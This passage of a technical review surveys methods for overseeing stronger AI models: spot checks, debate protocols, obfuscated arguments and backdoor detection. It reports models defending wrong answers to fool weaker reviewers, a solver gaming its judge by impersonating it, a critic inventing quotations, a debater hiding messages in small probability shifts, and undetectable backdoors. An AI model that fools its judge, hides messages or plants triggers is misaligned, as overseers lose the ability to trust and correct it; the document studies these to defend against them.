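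5. To remove that freedom, the prover must send a checksum of each level's list before anything else happens. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, and two different lists that are both close to the right one never have the same checksum. The prover has therefore committed itself to one list per level before it learns what the verifier will ask.

With d levels of dependence, the verifier sends the oracle roughly d/ε questions, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how small the soundness error must be. The verifier's own computation still grows with εℓ, so the method saves more of the lawyer's time than computing time.

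A second version uses cryptography and is closer to the schedule example. The prover compresses its whole list into a short code called a hash, which fixes every entry as long as the prover cannot find two lists with the same hash. It then proves that it has a list that matches the hash and leads to "accept". Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is at most

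(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < 1/e², or about 14%.

For ε = 1%, this takes 200 questions, whether the full computation used ten thousand or ten million. Raising the number to 459 reduces the chance of a miss to 1%. Unlike the first version, this one protects only against provers without the computing power to break the cryptography.

### Oracles with algebraic structure

The second assumption is about the oracle, and it doesn't require the computation to be robust. Suppose the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial over a finite number system. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the number system has 2^128 elements, they will almost certainly differ at a randomly chosen point.

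In Chen and colleagues' method, which builds on this fact, the prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all the questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. It then proves that these questions and answers lead to "accept". The verifier picks a random point u and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to the question G(u). If any answer is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial at almost every point, so one question to the oracle is enough.

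This works because the algebra spreads a local error across the whole object. It could work for a database, because a table of entries can be extended to a polynomial in a standard way. But someone trustworthy would have to provide the polynomial's values at points that match no entry in the table. This would be even harder for a lawyer, because G(u) is usually a number that doesn't encode any passage of a contract.

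### Are real tasks robust?

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result wouldn't mean much if a few changed judgements could reverse it. They also suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

Majority voting doesn't make every task robust enough for spot checks. Suppose a contract of 1,000 passages is acceptable only if every passage is, and five lawyers judge each passage. Even if the five always agree, changing three judgements on one passage reverses its verdict, and that can reverse the verdict on the contract. The computation tolerates only two changes in 5,000 judgements, so ε is 0.04%. The cryptographic method would need 2/ε = 5,000 judgements, as many as the full computation. Adding lawyers doesn't help, because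 the total number of judgements grows as fast as the number needed to reverse a passage.

A more lenient rule, which passes a contract if at least 90% of its passages are sound, does better because a few changed judgements usually don't affect the result. But they can change the result for a contract with exactly 900 sound passages out of 1,000, and the definition requires robustness on every input. An overseer using this rule would have to exclude borderline contracts or accept that the method guarantees nothing about them.

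Checking a random part of an answer is probably more promising for training, where one wrong verdict among thousands of examples may do little harm. The contract itself is less tolerant of errors, because a client who signs it could lose a great deal through one bad clause, just as a single line can open a security hole in a program. A model that aimed to cause harm would have good reason to concentrate it in one place.

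Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and have not tested their protocols experimentally. Their method also requires a written description of the computation, including how the human judgements combine into a verdict. Such a description may not exist for work that people don't know how to do themselves.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

In the methods above, the oracle's answers are correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the human reviewer may make mistakes when checking. They aim for "verifiability without transparency", meaning that a user decides whether to accept a claim by checking its content, without access to the model's internals. The model can explain itself at length, but only passed checks count as evidence.

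Their method requires two numbers for each check. The first, q, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the reviewer works correctly. For a random requirement from a list of J, q is 1 − 1/J. The second, c, is a lower limit on the chance that the reviewer does work correctly. In the worst case every botched check ends in a pass, so a false claim passes with probability at most

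q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄. If a check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim and stops. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the score must reach 20.

When the claim is false, the score does not rise on average, whatever the model replies. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair or worse. Such a gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. The guarantee therefore holds even though the reviewer stops as soon as the score is high enough, and even if the model adapts its replies to what has happened so far.

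For the schedule with 200 requirements and a reviewer who makes no mistakes, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.005, so reaching 20 takes 598 passes, as before. Zhang and colleagues' example has 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right at least 90% of the time. It takes 332 passes, which is far slower than reading all 100 requirements once. If the reviewer spends four passes in five following up suspicious entries and only the fifth on a random draw, the total rises to 1,663. Following up suspicions may well be the best way to find a conflict, but it doesn't count towards the score because nobody can say in advance how likely it is to succeed.

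### Why more checks can reject a true claim

Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes a true claim more likely to fail, because the model may cite the wrong record or the reviewer may misread the right one. If the model gives a usable reply with probability at least a, the chance that a true claim passes n checks is only guaranteed to be at least (ac)^n.

This can rule out long reviews even when the reviewer is very careful. Suppose the model always replies well and the reviewer is right 999 times in 1,000. The 100-requirement schedule then needs 299 passes, and a conflict-free schedule has a guaranteed chance of about 74% of getting through all of them.

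Zhang and colleagues call a review (δ, γ)-certified if its bounds guarantee a soundness error of at most δ and at least a 1 − γ chance of accepting a true claim from an honest model. The first requirement sets a minimum number of checks, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no number of checks meets both requirements, so the overseer needs better checks.

Their example of a better check is a test for matrix multiplication that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. A model claims that C is the product of two grids of numbers, A and B. The reviewer picks a random list t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The true product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4), but the model's C has 5 in place of the 4.

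| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (3, 7) | (3, 7) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 5) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (5, 11) | (5, 12) | fail |

Two of the four lists expose the error. A wrong C of any size fails the check at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. A reviewer who recomputed one random entry of a 20-by-20 grid would have only a 1 in 400 chance of finding a single wrong entry.

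For 20-by-20 grids, Zhang and colleagues set δ at 5% and γ at 10%, and assumed the reviewer would do each short check correctly about 99% of the time. Five checks meet both targets, with at most a 3.3% chance of accepting a false product and at least a 91% chance of accepting a true one. Four checks leave too high a chance of accepting a false product, and six leave too high a chance of rejecting a true one. Multiplying the grids directly would be an exact test, but Zhang and colleagues assumed the reviewer would get it right only 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a false product.

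The comparison depends on those assumptions. Direct multiplication also met both targets when Zhang and colleagues halved its assumed mental load. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks. An average success rate wouldn't be enough, because c has to hold even when the model gives accurate replies in a form designed to confuse.

### Questioning without guaranteed checks

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model reviews the answers of the first, the prover. The reviewer questions the prover and accepts or rejects its answer, but it makes no prescribed random checks and keeps no score. The simulations therefore test informal questioning, not the theorems. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table shows how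 many of the prover's initial answers the reviewer accepted without the prover ever changing them.

| Questions | Prover / reviewer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 |
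| HLE | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 |

On GPQA Diamond, the first two reviewers were good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, while the Gemini prover made too few mistakes to test its reviewer. On HLE, Haiku accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, and about 85% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better as a reviewer, yet 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only what it partly understood.

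In a further test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers, and 18 when Sonnet also knew that the reviewer was a smaller model. Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, 7 of 47. But honest mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, while the deliberate ones also covered questions that Haiku could probably have answered alone, so the difference doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch.

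### Checking an average instead of a case

Spot checks can also be used to audit a model's average quality, which is a different task. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), a model's owner claims, for instance, that a certain share of its outputs is harmless, and an auditor wants to confirm the figure to within a margin g. The owner evaluates on the order of 1/g² outputs, and the auditor re-evaluates only about 1/g. For a margin of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 evaluations for the owner and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors. The auditor still has to collect all 10,000 or so inputs if they must come from real users, but not if a public generator can supply synthetic ones. The resulting certificate covers a fixed model and the distribution of inputs used in the audit. Like any average score, it doesn't show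 whether a particular output is harmless.

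## Letting a second model look for the flaw

Random checks rarely catch a single deliberate mistake, because the overseer doesn't know where to look. A second model may be able to find it. In AI debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who wins. The judge can be a person or a weaker model, and only has to settle the point on which the two sides end up disagreeing.

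*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. A model submits a large, complex change to a program, and a critic claims one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model traces the function on that input and argues the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code the program relies on). The model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can now look up which version is installed without understanding the rest of the change.

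If the critic is wrong about the version, this objection fails, but the code could still contain a flaw that the critic didn't raise. So winning a debate is good evidence for an answer only if the critic could have found the best objection and had a reason to raise it.

### Following one line of argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate. Two models state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks a winner. Because only one can win, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test in each setting.

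One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a short debate can settle a long computation. Suppose the prover claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. It must then say how many are in each half. The lower half contains four (2, 3, 5 and 7) and the upper half two (11 and 13), so the prover has to lie about at least one of them. Say it claims four and three. The critic picks the upper half, the prover splits it again, and the critic follows the lie into 13–16, then 15–16, and finally to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that the prover's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Doubling the range adds only one more round.

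Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE from a debate in which both sides play optimally. A single prover is enough for this by Shamir's theorem, but debate also works when some steps require human judgement.

The judge's work is easy here, but the critic must know at every stage which half contains the lie. For a range up to 2^100, no real model could count the primes to find out. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

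Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, keep that assumption and calculate how little the judge needs to read. The prover writes down the result of each step in a computation, and the critic names one step that is wrong. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 give the location of the disputed step and three give its result and its two inputs.

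### Debaters with limited computing power

If both debaters have limited computing power, the dishonest one might have the easier task. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The prover writes out its argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic rechecks the steps and points to a wrong one, and the judge asks a person about only that step. If a contract has one faulty passage among 1,000, a lawyer needs to read only the passage that the critic picks out after checking them all. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

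Under the theorem, the debater on the correct side will probably win if it follows the honest strategy, whatever its opponent does. That debater is the prover if the answer is right and the critic if it is wrong. But the theorem guarantees nothing if the answer is wrong and the critic stays silent, whether through collusion or lack of skill. Training is supposed to prevent this, because a silent critic gives up a debate it could have won. A silent critic matters most after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues envisage running debates without a human judge and trusting the output unless the critic objects.

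The method's main drawback is that the model must write out a complete argument. In the code-review example, it would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. A recursive debate, like the one about primes, takes much less work because the prover only spells out the part in dispute, but it gives a dishonest prover a new way to win.

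### A flaw that neither side can find

Let N be the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that N is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them when N is large enough. Suppose the prover claims that N is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor of N.

Both models can run the test, which shows that at least one of these ten claims is false. But the critic must choose one to dispute, and it can't tell which is false without factoring N. If it guesses, the prover splits that range into ten smaller ones. For a 300-digit N, the critic might need about 150 correct guesses in a row.

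Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit the example to Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, and note that such arguments had also arisen naturally in experiments. The critic can't win by saying there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. In this example the judge could run the primality test, but most questions that need a debate have no such shortcut.

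### Estimating instead of finding

Prover-estimator debate replaces the critic with an estimator, which estimates the probability that each claim is true but doesn't have to identify which one is false.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward that depends on how far this estimate agrees with its answer.
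2. The prover says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the question into subclaims, with a rule for working out the answer from them.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and the rule turns it into a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. If the prover said "too low", it receives this number minus the earlier estimate. If it said "too high", it receives the estimate minus this number. The estimator's payoff is the exact opposite.
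5. The prover picks one subclaim to debate next, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the new estimate. The payoffs grow by a fixed factor, ρ, each round.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose the right answer is yes, the estimator says 30%, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's figures for the subclaims imply 90%, the prover gains 0.6 on average, before multiplying by the factor for the round. The estimator can avoid this loss by giving figures that still imply 30%, but then some of those figures must be wrong too. The prover moves the debate to one of them, and a human judgement eventually exposes the error.

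The estimator can also defeat the false claim that N is prime, without finding a factor. Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and neither side has any idea which. The estimator gives "N is prime" a probability of 0% and treats all ten ranges as equally likely to contain the factor, so each subclaim ("there is no factor in this range") gets 90%. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover can't gain by pointing out a contradiction. It could claim that 90% is too low for one of the ranges, but it would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, which averages out to zero. To do better, it would have to know something about where the factor is.

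Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator like this exists for every prover. On average over the questions, the prover can barely distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth. But the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That term is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only if each claim splits into a few subclaims.

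### Why some true arguments lose

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose a claim holds only if all 100 of its subclaims are true, and they are. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0%, saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It therefore gives each subclaim 99%. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing yet, and whichever subclaim it picks next, the estimator is wrong by only one percentage point, instead of 100 on the whole claim. An honest estimator would give the same figures if one subclaim really were false and it couldn't tell which, so the payoffs don't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones.

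An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any small group of subclaims. Suppose someone randomly alters the true answers to the subclaims, so that each answer changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every way of doing this, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. In the example with 100 subclaims, altering one answer at random changes each with probability 1% but always reverses the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

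Arguments that combine a lot of evidence can be far more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it works, and two-thirds do. Reversing the majority means reversing a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If the estimator assigns the claim a probability of 0%, its estimates must either be inconsistent or be wrong by at least 25 points about some study. The error can still shrink by a factor of four each round, and the payoffs grow by the same factor to compensate.

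An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

The corrected theorem requires stability for completeness but not for soundness. With d the depth of the decomposition, an honest prover with a stable argument, whose subclaims it can answer correctly, expects a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Whether the argument is stable or not, some estimator can hold any prover's average payoff to at most

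Pr[the prover's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as desired if the estimator uses enough computing power. A failure of stability can therefore make the method reject a true answer, but doesn't give a dishonest prover a way to profit from false ones. The loss of usefulness could be large, because a mathematical proof typically fails if any one step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on evidence.

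Soundness here is an average over many questions. A prover's reward in one debate is only weak evidence that its answer is right, so this method can train a model to answer most questions correctly but can't reliably check a single output.

### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

A later paper with four of the same authors, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), presents a debate with a guarantee for every question. The prover says which of its subclaims are true, and the critic calculates how easily a few errors among them could reverse the conclusion. If the argument is too fragile, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last subclaim.

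Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and the prover counts 66 that do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be unsound or unsupportive, so a critic picking one at random has a better than one in four chance of finding a bad one. If the prover counts only 50, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and the critic might have just a one in 50 chance of picking it. The critic would object that this second argument is too sensitive to a single error.

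With a one in four chance at each of three levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64. Running the debate 293 times raises the chance of catching it to 99%. This takes 293 human judgements, while the full argument could contain 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the lowest level. An honest prover wins every run if the person never makes a mistake. But as with repeated spot checks, rare human errors can make a true claim fail, so an overseer might have to tolerate some lost runs.

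Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. If the sensitivity is ρ at each of d levels, the critic and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d answers from the oracle, even when the critic is honest. In practice, the critic could predict many of those answers instead of asking a person.

### How often judges get it right

The theorems assume that the judge decides the last step correctly. Experiments test whether real judges reach the right verdict, often by comparing debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which is sometimes wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. Debate beat consultancy in studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), where the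 debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The improvement with debate is encouraging, though people still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. Combining several people's votes in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

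Model judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. But people don't always judge better than models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of claims correctly after a debate, while human judges got 70.1% right.

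A debate favours the truth only if the honest side is more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) provides partial evidence that it is, but the questions were subjective, and a model's beliefs can be false.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks at why debate helps some judges and not others. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Nobody told the critic which side to take. The table shows how much debate changed the judges' macro-F1 compared with consultancy. Macro-F1 is a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. For the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the table also shows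 how often the judges checked the solution themselves.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
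| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The instructions also affect the size of the gain. A simpler prompt for the first pair's judge reduced it from 14.0 points to 7.3.

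Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairs that benefited, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. A single critique can therefore replace a full debate, with less computation, when the judge can follow it up. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier evidence from Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invent some problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce outputs that are harder to criticise.

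A critique can be more valuable when the critic is much more capable than the judge, but a more capable critic can also deceive the judge more easily. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested how well weak overseers could oversee stronger models in four games, including debate and a game about code with hidden backdoors. For a given gap in skill, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen model became stronger.

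### Training a critic to win

The critics in that experiment gave their own opinion, but a critic trained to win debates may behave differently. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Under ordinary training, the model received a reward whenever the judge accepted its answer. Under debate training, the same model also played a critic, which received a reward whenever the judge rejected the answer. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

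Under ordinary training, the solver learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions contained them. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the rewards kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and ordinary training's peak. The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the slightly higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

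The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until Kenton and colleagues limited each critique to 150 words. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did, but late in training it rarely did so. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began to make up quotations. Letting the solver reply helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the standard one.

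Such a critic objects to nearly everything, so its objections are poor evidence of a flaw and the judge still has to check them. Training a critic to be truthful is also difficult. Kenton and colleagues used the right answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but it improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

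### Honest debates with a hidden aim

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still have an effect the overseer didn't want. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge never asked about the cause, and so never tests this suggestion.

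Holland and colleagues study this in a version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain judgements. At each step the prover reports a probability, and the critic can challenge it. The protocol has to tolerate small errors, because both sides estimate the probabilities from samples. A prover can use this tolerance to send a hidden message by shifting all its reports slightly up for one message or slightly down for another. A small enough shift barely affects the prover's chance of winning, but the shifts add up over the debate, and someone who reads the whole transcript can eventually recover the message.

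A short debate reveals little this way. In the least sensitive computations the theorem covers, the shift must be smaller than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. The amount revealed grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so, ignoring constant factors, conveying the message clearly would take nearly six million steps.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic also challenge the prover's average error over a window of recent steps. Chance errors tend to cancel out over many steps, while a constant shift doesn't. With a window of W steps, the judge can detect a shift about √W times smaller than in a single report, though this requires more checking. An honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a detectable constant shift wins less than 1% of the time. But a prover that alternated between upward and downward shifts,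 in a pattern its intended reader knew, could keep the average near zero.

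## Detecting a hidden trigger: what is provable and what is impossible

Proofs, spot checks and debates all test a model's answer. An overseer can also try to detect whether the input has triggered hidden behaviour, without judging the answer. Backdoors are good for studying this because somebody has planted the behaviour and there is a definite fact about which inputs trigger it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants. If the bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications, it will almost certainly miss the backdoor, because the trigger is so rare among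 them.

### Searching without the trigger

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an overseer who has a model but no triggering input cannot feasibly find some backdoors. One of their backdoors uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. An overseer who can run the classifier but not read its weights therefore has no feasible way to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

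Reading the weights doesn't always reveal a hidden trigger. For some simple models built from random features, the company training the model can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and the training data.

The search can be hard even when the attacker uses no cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers a patch of pixels that makes an image classifier give a particular label, whatever the rest of the image shows. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP. Someone who guesses the right patch must still confirm that it works on every image.

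Less sophisticated backdoors can be much easier to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic that is computed from a model's weights without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked candidate was the exact trigger token. But an attacker who knows the statistic can train the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor.

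An overseer who has the triggering input is in a better position, as ARC expected. In the bank's case, randomly changing the last digits of the loan amount would probably invalidate the signature, so the classifier would reject the application again. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a defence of this kind, which runs the classifier on copies of the input with random noise added. To use it, the bank must know roughly how much a trigger can alter an application, and an attacker who knows what noise the bank will add can design a trigger that still works.

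### The game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models detection on a given input as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game output 0 or 1, and both the original function and the backdoored one must come from a fixed class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
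2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must disagree with f on x*, but on a random input from D it may disagree with f with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on further random inputs, and must then accept or reject.

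The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the attacker's f* breaks the rule in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker is not allowed to choose the trigger, because no defence could then work in general. The attacker could find two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they differ as the trigger, and call either function the original. Nothing in the functions would determine which one has the backdoor.

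The order of the steps matters too, because an attacker who saw x* before choosing f could evade detection. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and all inputs are equally likely. The attacker could choose the f that returns 1 on x*, then remove that special case by choosing an f* that returns 1 on a different input. The defender would receive a function and an input on which it returns 0, which is also what the defender would almost always receive in the clean case.

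When the attacker has to choose f first, f almost certainly returns 0 on x*, so the backdoored function must return 1 on it. A clean function almost never returns 1 on a random input, so the defender can reject whenever the output is 1.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. For example, the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because its functions can produce either answer on any one input, but none of them returns 1 on two inputs. Learning a function from a class with a higher VC dimension takes more examples.

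Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and otherwise cannot.

The defender tries to work out what the original function would have output on the input being checked. To do this, the defender labels a batch of random inputs using the received function, learns a new function from those labels, and uses it to predict the output. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the received function's output.

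Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof then uses batches of 200,000 inputs. If the function has a backdoor, there is at most a 20% chance that a batch contains an input on which f* and f disagree, which could make that batch's prediction wrong. Because the batches are independent, the affected ones will almost never be the majority in a long vote. Larger batches would give the learner more data but would also be more likely to include a corrupted label.

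Even with correct labels, the best learning method may mispredict about 0.5% of inputs. Voting may not correct this, because the learner could get the same difficult input wrong in every batch. Allowing for both kinds of error, the defender wins at least 98.5% of games. The 0.5% is an average over random inputs, so it applies to the trigger only because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that the learner gets wrong.

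No defence can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the attacker finds 999 inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers, and gives each input a probability of one in a million. The attacker picks the original pattern at random and, if the trigger is one of these inputs, reverses only the answer on that input. The new pattern is as random as the old one, so the defender can only guess. This limits the defender's confidence to about 99.95%.

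According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of parameters. By that estimate, a network with a billion parameters would be defendable only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one in a billion inputs. A rarer backdoor is harder to find by testing but easier to defend against by relearning, because it contaminates fewer of the examples used.

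Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that starts from the received function instead of from scratch. The defender picks a random function from its neighbourhood, with closer functions more likely, and rejects if the two disagree on the given input. Because f and f* are so similar, their neighbourhoods are nearly the same, and most functions in either will give the original answer on the trigger. A single draw achieves almost the same confidence, although making it may take a lot of computation.

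### Defence can be easier than learning

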